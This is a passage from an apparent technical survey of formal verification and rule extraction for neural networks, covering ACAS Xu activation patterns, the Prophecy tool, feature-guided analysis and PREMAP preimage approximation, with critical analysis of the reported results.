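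The original design looks up the advisory in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain that the table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics, and that 45 small neural networks can replace it in under 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options, from 0 to 100 seconds). That leaves five inputs:

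- the distance to the other aircraft, in feet
- the angle to the other aircraft, in radians counterclockwise from the drone's direction of flight
- the other aircraft's heading relative to the drone's, also in radians
- the drone's speed and the other aircraft's speed, in feet per second.

Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such testing can't rule out errors in a network, because its inputs are continuous and it may give a wrong advisory for inputs between the tested points.

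Gopinath and colleagues chose the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and zero seconds until loss of vertical separation. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. They had 384,221 inputs with known labels. In this system, the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

### Learning patterns from neuron states

The method works on one hidden layer at a time:

1. Run the network on every labelled input. Record which neurons in the layer are on, and which advisory the network gives.
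2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the advisory from these on/off states.
3. Treat each path through the tree as an activation pattern for the advisory at its end. Discard the path if any input that follows it gets a different advisory.
4. Sort the remaining patterns by support, and pass them to the verifier.

Learning took an average of 45 seconds per layer. Each pattern then needs only one verifier call unless the proof fails, whereas the greedy search could need up to 58 calls on this network for a single starting input.

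The trees produced thousands of patterns, and most of them cover very little. These are the results for layer 5:

| Advisory | Patterns without exceptions in the data | Support of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 834 | 109,417 |
| Strong right | 1,590 | 2,133 |
| Strong left | 1,745 | 2,097 |
| Weak right | 1,139 | 1,324 |
| Weak left | 776 | 120 |

The largest pattern for "clear of conflict" covers about 28% of the data, while each pattern for a turn covers less than 1%. The method therefore found one broad condition under which the drone carries on as before, but only small parts of the conditions under which it turns. An engineer can learn little from the turn patterns about when the drone will avoid another aircraft.

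The choice of layer also affects how many inputs a pattern covers. The largest patterns for "clear of conflict" in layers 1 to 4 cover between 25,000 and 52,000 inputs, and the largest in layer 5 covers at least twice as many. This makes sense if later layers group together the inputs that the network treats alike. But Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too close to the output, where a pattern can cover every input with the required answer and so add no information beyond the answer itself.

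Some applications don't need the proof. On a larger digit classifier, the researchers kept the patterns that were accurate enough on 5,000 validation images. Whenever a new image matched one of these patterns at an early layer, they skipped the rest of the network and returned the pattern's answer. With the accuracy threshold at 98%, this reduced running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. One extra error in 250 images may be acceptable for faster digit recognition, but it would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

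### Strengthening a pattern after a counterexample

If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method finds the other neurons in the layer that have the same state on every data point that follows the pattern. It adds those states to the pattern and tries the proof again. If this also fails, it picks a single data point and fixes every neuron in the layer to its state on that point. If the proof still fails, it discards the pattern.

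In the four-neuron network, the point the method picks can determine whether it repairs a pattern or discards it. The tree learned the rule "if $v_1$ is on, class 1 wins", and (4, 3) was a counterexample. Four data points follow the rule, but $v_2$ is on for two of them and off for the other two, so they have no further state in common. The method then has to copy the neuron states of a single point. If it picks (1, −3), where $v_2$ is off, it gets the sound rule "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off". If it picks (3, 1), where $v_2$ is on, the new rule still admits (4, 3), and the method discards the pattern.

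The two repairs also differ greatly in how much of the pattern's support they keep. Adding the shared states shrinks the region but keeps all of the support, because every supporting data point already has those states. Copying a single point's states keeps only the data points that match it on every neuron in the layer, which could be very few.

This makes it hard to say how much of the 28% survived. Reluplex proved a strengthened version of the layer-5 pattern within five minutes. Gopinath and colleagues write that this took two refinement steps, which suggests that they copied the pattern of a single input. But they also report constraining 48 neurons, and copying an input would fix all 50, unless the original pattern had already fixed the other two. They do not report the support of the strengthened pattern. The figure of 109,417 is for the original pattern, which is not sound, so it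 is only an upper limit for the strengthened one.

The strengthened pattern is also very hard to read because it consists of dozens of on/off conditions on hidden neurons. To translate it into conditions on the inputs, one would also have to fix the states of the 200 neurons in layers 1 to 4. Each combination of these states gives one convex region, by the theorem in the previous section. But there are up to $2^{200}$ combinations, and listing those that occur is infeasible.

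Some of these regions were extracted from the data, and Reluplex proved all 3,600 of them, in about a minute each. People can inspect such regions more easily by looking at a box inside each one. But the 3,600 regions correspond to only 5,532 data points, or about 1.5 per region. They also seem to come from a small part of the input space. In all twenty boxes listed in the paper's appendix, the other aircraft's heading is between −3.14 and −3.13, so it is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the drone.

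### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

Layer patterns can also help prove properties that engineers have already written down. Suppose that A is a region of inputs and B is the required advisory. If a pattern σ guarantees B, it is enough to show that every input in A follows σ:

$$A \Rightarrow \sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma \Rightarrow B, \quad\text{so}\quad A \Rightarrow B$$

This resembles the assume-guarantee rule for systems made of parts, with the earlier and later layers of one network as the parts. It can save time because the proof of A ⇒ σ involves only the layers up to the pattern. The proof of σ ⇒ B doesn't depend on A, so it can be reused for any other property with the same B. It is difficult to find a σ that is wide enough to contain all of A and narrow enough to guarantee B.

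Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties, whose definitions they corrected after the paper first appeared. Each requires the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout a region:

- **Property 1:** the other aircraft is 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) to the left of the drone's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Both aircraft are fast.
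- **Property 2:** the other aircraft is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, at least 0.7 radians to either side, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The speeds can be anything in the system's range.
- **Property 3:** the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and very slow, and the drone is very fast. The angle and heading can be anything.

For each property, they chose the pattern that covered the most data points in A. It was the same layer-5 pattern every time.

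| Property | Data points in A | Of these, points that follow the pattern | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 7,618 | 5,276 (69%) | unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 441 | 256 (58%) | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For Property 1, Reluplex took five minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern guarantees "clear of conflict" and two minutes to prove that every input in A follows it. Learning the trees for all six layers took another four and a half minutes, so the method was still faster than the direct proof. The strengthened pattern's support is at least 195, because all 195 data points in A must follow it.

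For Properties 2 and 3, many data points in A don't follow the pattern, so A ⇒ σ is false and the rule can't be applied. The researchers instead used the pattern to divide up the work. For each data point in A that followed the pattern, they recorded the states of all neurons up to layer 5. Reluplex then proved, for each combination of states, that every input in A with that combination gets "clear of conflict". To check the rest of A, they computed a box inside the region of inputs that share each combination, divided the space outside the boxes into pieces, and checked the pieces in parallel. The second set of times in the table is for the slowest piece.

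The layer pattern only determined which regions to prove first and is not an intermediate step in these two proofs. Strengthening also seems to have reduced the pattern's support considerably. The 5,276 and 256 data points add up to exactly 5,532, so the 3,600 proved regions are probably the ones from these two proofs. If those data points had followed the strengthened pattern, its existing proof would already have covered their regions, and there would have been little reason to prove thousands of them separately.

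The method also probably didn't save much computation on Property 2. At a minute each, 3,600 proofs take 60 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues had proved the same property directly on the same network in 2017, in about 50 hours. The comparison is rough because the hardware may have differed, but most of the speedup probably came from running many checks at once. A fairer baseline, which the paper doesn't include, would have been to cut A into pieces without using any patterns and check those in parallel.

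### The same properties with current verifiers

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. This avoids many splits, but the direct proof of Property 2 still needed 548,496. Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors mean its proofs are not fully guaranteed.

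Current tools are so much faster that splitting these proofs is no longer worthwhile. Property 2 is one of the ten original ACAS Xu properties in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues identify instances only by number, but the order of the list shows which one is Property 2. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using Claude Code, proved it in 8 seconds, more than 20,000 times faster than the earlier 50 hours. Another tool, nnenum, took 36 seconds without a graphics processor.

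The competition includes properties similar to the other two. One has the same region as Property 1 but uses a different one of the 45 networks. Reluplex took five and a half hours on it in 2017, and the 2026 winner took 2 seconds. The other has the same region and network as Property 3 but a slightly different requirement, that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold. The winner proved this in about 2 seconds as well.

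Faster verifiers could be more useful for finding preconditions than for splitting proofs. In 2019, each proof took long enough that adding dozens of constraints at once was a reasonable shortcut. If a proof takes seconds, one can add neurons one at a time and stop as soon as the pattern is sound, or start from the strengthened pattern and remove neurons as in the previous section. One could also try all 834 patterns for "clear of conflict" instead of only the largest. The competition results don't show how well this would work, because the ACAS Xu instances restrict inputs to given ranges, while a layer pattern restricts hidden neurons, and inputs from almost anywhere in the input space can satisfy it.

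### What the experts' confirmation is worth

A proof can show what the network does but not whether it should do it, so Gopinath and colleagues relied on experts in the ACAS Xu system to judge that. The clearest example is the previous section's finding that neither speed matters at a certain distance, angle and heading. The experts called this finding valid and new. It came from a layer-2 pattern for "clear of conflict" with a support of 51,704.

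Under these conditions, the other aircraft is eight nautical miles directly behind the drone and flying roughly the opposite way. The two are moving apart, so neither needs to turn, however fast they are going. The property may be new in that nobody had written it down, but anyone who knows the geometry could have predicted it. The confirmation is still useful because it adds a judgement that the advisory is correct, which a verifier can't supply, though in this case the correct advisory is obvious.

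The paper also doesn't report how many experts there were, what they saw, or whether they rejected anything. Some of the confirmed properties were based on boxes from patterns that Reluplex failed to prove within 12 hours. For those boxes, the experts' agreement is evidence that the network should give a certain advisory throughout the box, but it isn't evidence that the network actually does so.

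*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, gives more detail about what experts contributed. It grouped labelled ACAS Xu inputs into clusters that shared an advisory, and used Reluplex to check the 40 densest. The checks proved 18 clusters completely safe, and experts agreed. In six others, they found inputs with a different advisory. The network's developers suggested that these were likely to be real errors if they had the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network gets right. Four clusters still had errors under this criterion. The experts accepted these errors as genuine, but considered them border cases not important enough to worry about.

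Something similar happened with one of the original ten properties. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, but this failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and the failures were later deemed acceptable.

These judgements may well be right, but the experts made them after seeing what the networks did, and some had built the networks. Their confirmation is a useful plausibility check but weak independent evidence. The lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replace is a better reference. On another of the ten properties, Reluplex found an input where a network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Comparing each proved region with the table's entries inside it would test many more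 situations than experts can review by hand.

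## Proved and unproved rules from the Prophecy tool

The tree-learning method from the previous section has since become a tool called Prophecy. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the version that NASA has published, and the same researchers (2026) demonstrated it at ICSE, a software engineering conference. The tool makes rules easier to find and can search much larger networks for them. But its proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules do, and for CLIP, the largest model the researchers tried, the rules did about as well as guessing.

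### Thresholds and three commands

The original patterns recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. Prophecy can also compare a neuron's value with any number, as in "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6". A rule is a list of such comparisons for one layer, all of which must hold.

Thresholds can express conditions that on/off patterns can't. In the four-neuron network, no input satisfies any of the sound on/off patterns for $y_1 > 1$. The threshold rule $v_3 > 1$ captures this postcondition exactly, because $v_4$ is off whenever $v_3$ is on, which makes $y_1$ equal to $v_3$. The disadvantage is that the tree has many more possible splits. With 348 training images, there are up to 347 possible thresholds per neuron, compared with a single on/off split.

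The tool has three commands:

- *analyze* uses the tree-learning method to find rules without exceptions in labelled data, then tests them on separate data.
- *prove* takes the rule with the most support for a given label and passes it to the verifier Marabou.
- *monitor* applies the rules to new inputs while the network is in use. It reports "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which kind of rule the input satisfies more often, and "uncertain" if there is a tie. A later section covers a replication study that tested this use.

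The postcondition can be that the network gives a certain answer or that its answer is correct. A verifier can't prove correctness, because nobody can supply the correct answer for every possible input. For a model that predicts the noise of an aerofoil, the researchers wanted errors below 0.192. They instead required the output to stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs on the supporting examples. A prediction can meet that requirement and still be far from the true value.

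The notes published with NASA's *DNN-Prophecy*, the public code, describe it as research software that cannot assess the accuracy of its own rules.

### What a successful proof covers

A rule is a statement about all inputs: whenever the layer's values meet the thresholds, the network gives label c. The *prove* command checks a narrower statement:

1. Collect the training examples that satisfy the rule.
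2. Find the lowest and highest value of each input among these examples. Do the same for every neuron in the layer, including those that the rule doesn't mention.
3. For each rival label, ask Marabou whether any input within all these ranges gives the rival a higher score than c.
4. If Marabou finds such an input or runs out of time, fix every neuron in the layer at its value for one supporting example, and ask again about the remaining rivals.
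5. If that fails too, fix the inputs at that example's values as well.

(The published pseudocode has the inequality in step 3 the wrong way round. This must be a misprint, because the supporting examples would then count as counterexamples and no proof could succeed.)

The ranges in step 2 lie inside the region that the rule describes and can be much smaller than it. In the four-neuron network, the sound rule "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off" has two supporting data points, (1, −3) and (−1, −3). Prophecy would therefore let $x_1$ vary between −1 and 1 but fix $x_2$ at −3, so the proof would cover only a line segment, although the rule holds on an entire wedge of the plane. The first attempt proves the rule over its whole region only if the region contains nothing outside the ranges, although Gopinath and colleagues describe it as a proof over the whole region.

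Step 4 proves almost nothing, because the input to a feed-forward network affects the output only through the values in the layer. Once all of these are fixed, the only possible output is the network's output for the chosen example. The proof would succeed for any network and any correctly labelled example, and it doesn't require a verifier. Step 5 should only matter if the solver times out or makes a rounding error. Gopinath and colleagues present the fallback as a guarantee that the procedure ends with a proof, so anyone who relies on a "proved" rule needs to know which step proved it.

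### Rules for the digits 5 and 2

The researchers demonstrated the tool on a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 32 neurons and a final layer of ten. They looked for rules that identify when the network classifies each digit correctly, and for rules that identify its mistakes. In the table, precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that have the predicted label, and recall is the share of images with that label that satisfy the rule.

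| Label | Layer and conditions | Support | Test precision | Test recall | Proof over the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | final layer, 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78% | all nine rival digits, 15 seconds |
| 2 | hidden layer, 15 on/off states | 917 | 95% | 18% | six of nine rivals, 20 minutes |
| mistake | hidden layer, 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% | none reported |

Most of the proof of the rule for 5 is simple arithmetic. The final layer appears to hold the ten scores that determine the network's answer. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits the scores for eight of the other digits to 1,778.3 or less, so none of those eight can win. The verifier only had to rule out 9, whose score can be as high as 2,664. The rule therefore shows little more than that the network answers 5 when the score for 5 is high and the others are low. The 2019 paper advised against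 choosing a layer too close to the output because of this problem.

The proof also doesn't establish the rule itself. A score of 2,300 for 5 and 2,600 for 9 would satisfy every threshold, but the network would output 9. Perhaps no image produces these scores, but the proof shows only that no image within the ranges gives 9 the highest score.

Similarly, the 78% recall is for the rule, and the proved region could contain fewer images. An image falls outside the region if even one pixel is brighter or darker than in all 4,332 supporting images. For a new image that satisfies the rule and comes from the same source, the chance of this is at most about 2 in 4,333 per pixel. Over 784 pixels and ten scores, the total is at most 37%. The actual chance is probably much smaller, since many pixels near the centre will already range from black to white in the supporting images. The *prove* command can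 measure this coverage, but the researchers don't report it.

The rule for 2 is a better test because it uses a hidden layer. Marabou proved that the network ranks 2 above each of the digits 4 to 9 within the rule's ranges, but it timed out on the comparisons with 0, 1 and 3. The postcondition is therefore unproved, since the network could still answer 0, 1 or 3. The rule may also be false, because about one in nineteen test images that satisfy it is not a correctly classified 2. However, some of these images could be other digits that the network mistakes for a 2, which wouldn't contradict the rule.

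The rule for mistakes can't be proved, but it matches about half of the roughly 107 training images that the network gets wrong. Its precision on test images is 80%, far higher than the network's overall error rate, so the hidden layer contains some information about when the network will fail.

### Rules for CLIP's mistakes

CLIP is an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits an image, so it can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best. Gopinath and colleagues tested it on 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks, and it classified 98.12% of them correctly. They then looked for rules that predict whether CLIP is right, using 400 images it classified correctly and 97 it got wrong. Those 97 are probably all of its mistakes, since the accuracy figure implies about that many.

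They recorded the activations of one layer in the middle of the model, 1,024 for each of 257 tokens, or 263,168 per image. Most of the tokens represent patches of the image. Prophecy found its rules in 81 seconds. The reported percentages imply that it learned them from 348 images, of which CLIP got 48 wrong, and tested them on 149, of which CLIP got 49 wrong.

| Rule predicts that CLIP is | Conditions | Support | Training precision | Test precision | Share of all test images |
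|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 6 | 277 | 100% | 67.0% (69 of 103) | 67.1% |
| wrong | 3 | 21 | 100% | 36.4% (4 of 11) | 32.9% |

The last column gives the base rate, the precision a rule would have if it picked test images at random. The first rule does no better than the base rate. CLIP was right on 67.0% of the images that satisfied the rule and 67.4% of those that didn't. The second rule found four mistakes among eleven images, where random selection would find 3.6 on average. These results provide no evidence for the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that the rules show potential in capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour.

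They also tried separate rules for cars and trucks. The rules for correctly classified cars and correctly classified trucks each had a test precision of 59%. Both are well above the 34% base rate, but that is a weak baseline because CLIP was right on 70% of the cars in the test set and 64% of the trucks. A rule that only recognised cars, without predicting CLIP's mistakes, would therefore have been more precise than the car rule they found.

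### Why rules without exceptions fail on new images

Prophecy discards every path that has an exception, so a rule's 100% training precision is not evidence for it. With 263,168 neurons and 348 images, a path could very easily have no exceptions by chance.

Suppose that none of the neurons had anything to do with CLIP's mistakes. Sorting the 348 images by one neuron's value would then put them in an order unrelated to whether CLIP was right. The probability that the six lowest images are all among the 48 mistakes is

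$$\frac{48}{348}\cdot\frac{47}{347}\cdot\frac{46}{346}\cdot\frac{45}{345}\cdot\frac{44}{344}\cdot\frac{43}{343} \approx \frac{1}{190{,}000}$$

The tree can split on the lowest or highest values of each neuron, which gives it 526,336 chances to separate six mistakes from all the correct images by accident. On average, about three thresholds would do so. The tree can then repeat the search within the remaining images, so a few more conditions can produce a larger group. Accidental rules are even easier to find for correct answers, because 86% of the training images were classified correctly.

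A result about decision trees gives another way to see this. The VC dimension of a learning method is the size of the largest set of examples that it can label in every possible way. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, prove that for a tree with a single threshold and ℓ features, it is the largest d for which

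$$2\ell \ge \binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$$

For 263,168 features, d is 21, so for some set of 21 examples, a single threshold on one neuron could reproduce any of the roughly two million possible labellings. Real images usually won't form such a set, but the tree also uses more than one threshold.

Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, a page from a machine learning course, recommends limiting a tree's depth and requiring a minimum number of examples in each group. Neither would help much here, because the rule for correct answers has only six conditions and 277 supporting images. It would be better to reduce the number of neurons before learning the tree, or to collect more of CLIP's mistakes. Collecting more mistakes would require many images, since CLIP makes fewer than two mistakes per hundred images.

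### Rules for features of a scene

Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, try to make rules over neurons easier to read by linking neurons to features that people can name, such as a shadow on a runway. They use the same tree-learning method, but label each image by whether the feature is present instead of by the network's output.

Engineers could then translate a requirement into neuron values. For example, the network might be required to estimate the aircraft's position accurately whenever the centre line is visible. Engineers would replace "the centre line is visible" with the rule for that feature and give the result to a verifier. The proof would cover the images that satisfy the rule, so it would miss some images with a visible centre line if the rule's recall is low, and include some without one if its precision is low. The researchers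 leave such proofs to future work.

The first case study was TaxiNet, a vision network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway and in which direction it points. The researchers labelled 450 images by hand, learned rules from half of them and tested the rules on the rest. The labelling also showed that every image was taken in daytime, under cloud and with good visibility, so these images couldn't provide a rule for darkness or fog.

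The second was YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that detects objects in street scenes. This study used 2,000 images for learning and 2,000 for testing, with labels that came with the dataset. The results for some of the features were:

| Network | Feature | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | centre line present | 93% | 100% |
| | centre line absent | 100% | 12% |
| | shadow present | 100% | 69% |
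| | aircraft on the centre line | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| | no skid marks | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | vehicle present | 91% | 59% |
| | vehicle absent | 69% | 31% |
| | parked vehicle present | 71% | 20% |

Gopinath and colleagues suggest using the centre-line rules as a monitor that accepts images with a line and rejects those without one. A monitor that rejected only images matching the "absent" rule would reject 12% of the images without a line. One that accepted only images matching the "present" rule would reject more of them, but 7% of the images it accepted would have no line.

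The street-scene rules contain information about whether a feature is present. Every image either has a given feature or lacks it, so the base rates for presence and absence add up to 100%. The precisions of the two rules for vehicles add up to 160%, so on average each rule beats its base rate by 30 percentage points. The average gain is between 20 and 24 points for the other three features, and less than 2 points for CLIP.

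The YOLOv4-Tiny layer has 798,720 neurons, three times as many as the CLIP layer, so a large number of neurons doesn't always make the rules useless. The street-scene study had almost six times as many training images, and a network that detects vehicles and pedestrians is likely to represent them. CLIP's mistakes may have many different causes that share no pattern in the layer the researchers chose.

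### Evaluations on other networks

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, an independent replication with the same main title, wrote a new implementation and tried it on other data. They couldn't repeat the original experiments because TaxiNet belongs to Boeing and the trained YOLOv4-Tiny network wasn't available. They used MNIST and a set of microscope images of three types of lymphoma, and kept the rule with the highest training recall for each feature. These are the averages over all features:

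| Data | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The replication had far more data, which probably explains part of its higher precision, but its task was also easier. Its features are the network's own classes or combinations of them, such as "the digit is 1, 4 or 7" to represent a straight line. None is a separate property of the scene, like a shadow. At least eight of the fourteen MNIST rules are conditions on the network's ten final scores, as with Prophecy's rule for 5. For lymphoma, the researchers kept only image patches that a network had classified with more than 95% confidence, which removed many difficult cases. The results show that trees can reliably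 predict a network's classes from its neurons, but they provide little evidence about whether the method finds features the network wasn't trained to recognise.

Precision stayed high on other networks, but recall varied widely. Average recall on MNIST was 60%, 76% and 82% for three architectures. On lymphoma data, recall for one architecture ranged from 67% to 90% depending on which part of the data the network was trained on. An engineer who retrains a network would therefore have to extract and test the rules again.

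Formica and colleagues also tried all 375 combinations of two, three or four digits. A single rule for "1 or 6" had a recall of 94%, compared with 88% for "6 or 9", even though 6 and 9 look more alike to people. So a precise rule for a group of digits doesn't show that the network uses the visual feature that people associate with that group. The same caution applies to the rules for shadows and skid marks, although the researchers in that study also found that the pixels affecting the neurons were in the right part of the image.

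Keeping only one path through the tree partly explains the low recall. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combines several paths, and an image satisfies the combined rule if it follows any one of them. An image can follow only one path, so the combined rule's recall is the sum of the recalls of its paths. With ten paths, average test recall on MNIST rose from 59.6% to 85.3%, while precision fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%. Lymphoma recall rose from 53.9% to 84.7%. This study is less independent than the first because Gopinath co-authored its replication package.

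The combined rules are much longer. On MNIST, it took an average of 780 conditions to reach 95% recall on the training images, compared with 20 for a single path. Recall on the test images was about 92%. But on a second lymphoma network, about 11 conditions gave 96% test recall, so how readable a broad rule is depends heavily on the network.

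## Computing the set of inputs that give a required output

Prophecy's rules came from labelled examples, and some failed on new images because there were too few examples. Preimage approximation needs no dataset. An engineer supplies a network, a bounded region of inputs and a required output, and a program uses the network's weights to compute which part of the region gives that output. PREMAP, the program that most later work builds on, returns this part as a set of convex pieces and proves each piece sound. But there can be hundreds of pieces, and the usual measure of how much they cover can be misleading.

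### Why the exact set is out of reach

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) point out in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* that solving each of a network's linear regions exactly takes time exponential in the number of neurons. An exact method took 52 minutes on a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

There is probably no fast way to compute this set exactly. Finding one input that breaks a property is already NP-complete. Listing all such inputs is at least as hard as counting them, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting them is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class that contains the counting versions of NP problems. The proof translates logical formulas into networks so that each way of making a formula true corresponds to exactly one input that breaks the property.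 A fast way to count those inputs would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

Marzari and colleagues also describe an exact method that works with any complete verifier. The verifier checks whether a region contains an input that breaks the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If both exist, the method halves the region and repeats the checks on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, the method found that 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) broke the property. The number of halvings grows so quickly that the method is impractical for even moderately large networks.

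### One ReLU between two lines

PREMAP avoids exact computation by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Suppose a network is a single ReLU, its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output must be at least 0.5. The preimage, which is the set of inputs that meet this requirement, is the interval from 0.5 to 1.

The line αx stays on or below the ReLU for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the output is at least 0.5 wherever 0.8x ≥ 0.5, or x ≥ 0.625. Every such x is in the preimage, so this set is an under-approximation, and it covers 75% of the preimage.

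The line 0.5x + 0.5 is on or above the ReLU throughout the range, so the output can reach 0.5 only where 0.5x + 0.5 ≥ 0.5, which means x ≥ 0. This interval contains the whole preimage and is twice as long, so it is an over-approximation.

An under-approximation of this set is a sound precondition. An over-approximation can contain inputs that violate the postcondition, so it isn't sound, but any input outside it will definitely not give the required output.

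Raising α to 1 makes the under-approximation exact. Splitting the ReLU's input range at zero makes both estimates exact, because the ReLU is linear on each side.

### How PREMAP builds the set

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extend the 2023 method, which computed mainly under-approximations, to handle both kinds. For an under-approximation, the program works as follows:

1. Write the postcondition as linear inequalities on the output. "The top class is 5" becomes nine inequalities, each requiring the score for 5 minus a rival's score to be at least zero.
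2. Find a linear function of the inputs that stays below each of these differences throughout the region. The program replaces every ReLU that could be either on or off with a pair of lines, and works backwards from the output to the inputs.
3. Require each of these linear functions to be at least zero. Together with the limits of the region, these inequalities define a polytope, a bounded convex shape with flat sides. Every input inside it meets the postcondition.
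4. Run the network on random inputs from the region to estimate how much of the preimage the polytope misses.
5. Split the region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the inputs that turn a chosen neuron on from those that turn it off.
6. Compute a polytope for each part, adjusting the slopes of the lines so that it captures as much volume as possible.
7. Choose the part where the polytope misses most, split it, and continue until the coverage reaches a target or the program reaches its limit.

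The parts don't overlap, so the result is a union of disjoint polytopes. It is sound whenever the program stops. To compute an over-approximation, the program uses upper bounds in step 2 and makes the polytopes as small as possible.

Halving an input's range works well when there are few inputs, because a smaller range often fixes the states of several neurons at once. With hundreds of inputs, halving every range even once would produce too many parts, so the program splits on neurons instead.

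Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the 20-neuron network, which assigns a position in a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking spaces. The correct area for the first space is a 1 × 1 square in one corner. Before any splitting, their published inequalities give an under-approximation that covers at most 64% of that area and an over-approximation about 39% larger than it. In the experiments, four polytopes covered 95.7% of the preimage after 1.1 seconds, while the exact answer has ten polytopes.

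### Coverage, pieces and time

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' under-approximation results. For the control tasks, it shows the widest region they tried. The program stops when it reaches its coverage target, which was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others, so these figures are not the maximum coverage it could achieve.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
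|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 neurons in total | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance (VCAS) | 4, one of them constant | 21 neurons in total | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 |
| Landing a spacecraft on the moon | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 |
| Bringing an aircraft into formation | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 |
| MNIST, every pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |

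The region in the MNIST result contains only small variations of one image, so it is a much narrower condition than the class patterns of Geng and colleagues, which apply anywhere in the input space.

A slightly larger input region can also make the problem much harder. When the pixels in a 3 × 3 patch at the centre of an image could take any value, one polytope covered the whole region, but with a 4 × 4 patch, 678 polytopes covered only 43% of the preimage.

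The 2024 version made two main improvements. It chooses which input to halve by estimating how close the sampled points are to satisfying the inequalities, which roughly halved the running time on the control tasks. When it splits a neuron, it also applies the resulting condition to the rest of the network, which tightens the other bounds. On the MNIST task in the table, this raised coverage from 16.5% to 75.1%.

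*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which improves neuron splitting further. The original program prioritized neurons that divided the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 chooses neurons with the loosest linear bounds, so each split removes more error. It also skips slow calculations on parts where the samples suggest there is nothing to gain, and draws new samples when a part has too few. The first two changes contributed most of the speedup.

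Both programs were tested on traffic signs with a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels that could take any colours. On a convolutional network, PREMAP reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 36% of cases, and PREMAP2 did so in 70%. On a fully connected network, the figures were 50% and 85%. At most 108 of the 3,072 inputs vary in these tests, so the results give little evidence of how either program would perform if the whole image could vary.

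PREMAP2's advantage over PREMAP on the control tasks depends on how PREMAP splits the problem. When both programs split on neurons, PREMAP2 reached 75% coverage of the moon-landing preimage in 30 seconds, while PREMAP was still at 49% after ten minutes. But PREMAP does better on these tasks when it splits on inputs. On one region of the aircraft-formation task, it reached 75% that way in about three minutes, while PREMAP2, splitting on neurons, reached only 47% in ten. The hardware differed, but input splitting is clearly still useful for these tasks.

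### What share of a region satisfies a property

When a property fails somewhere in a region, an engineer may want to know whether it fails almost everywhere or only in one corner. Because the polytopes are disjoint, adding their volumes and dividing by the volume of the region gives a lower bound on the share of the region where the property holds.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to encounters in which the first aircraft climbs while the other, up to 8,000 feet below, descends. The correct advisory is "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, they computed six polytopes showing that the network gives this advisory in at least 90.8% of the region. Confirming a 90% threshold took 12 seconds for pole balancing and 7 minutes for moon landing.

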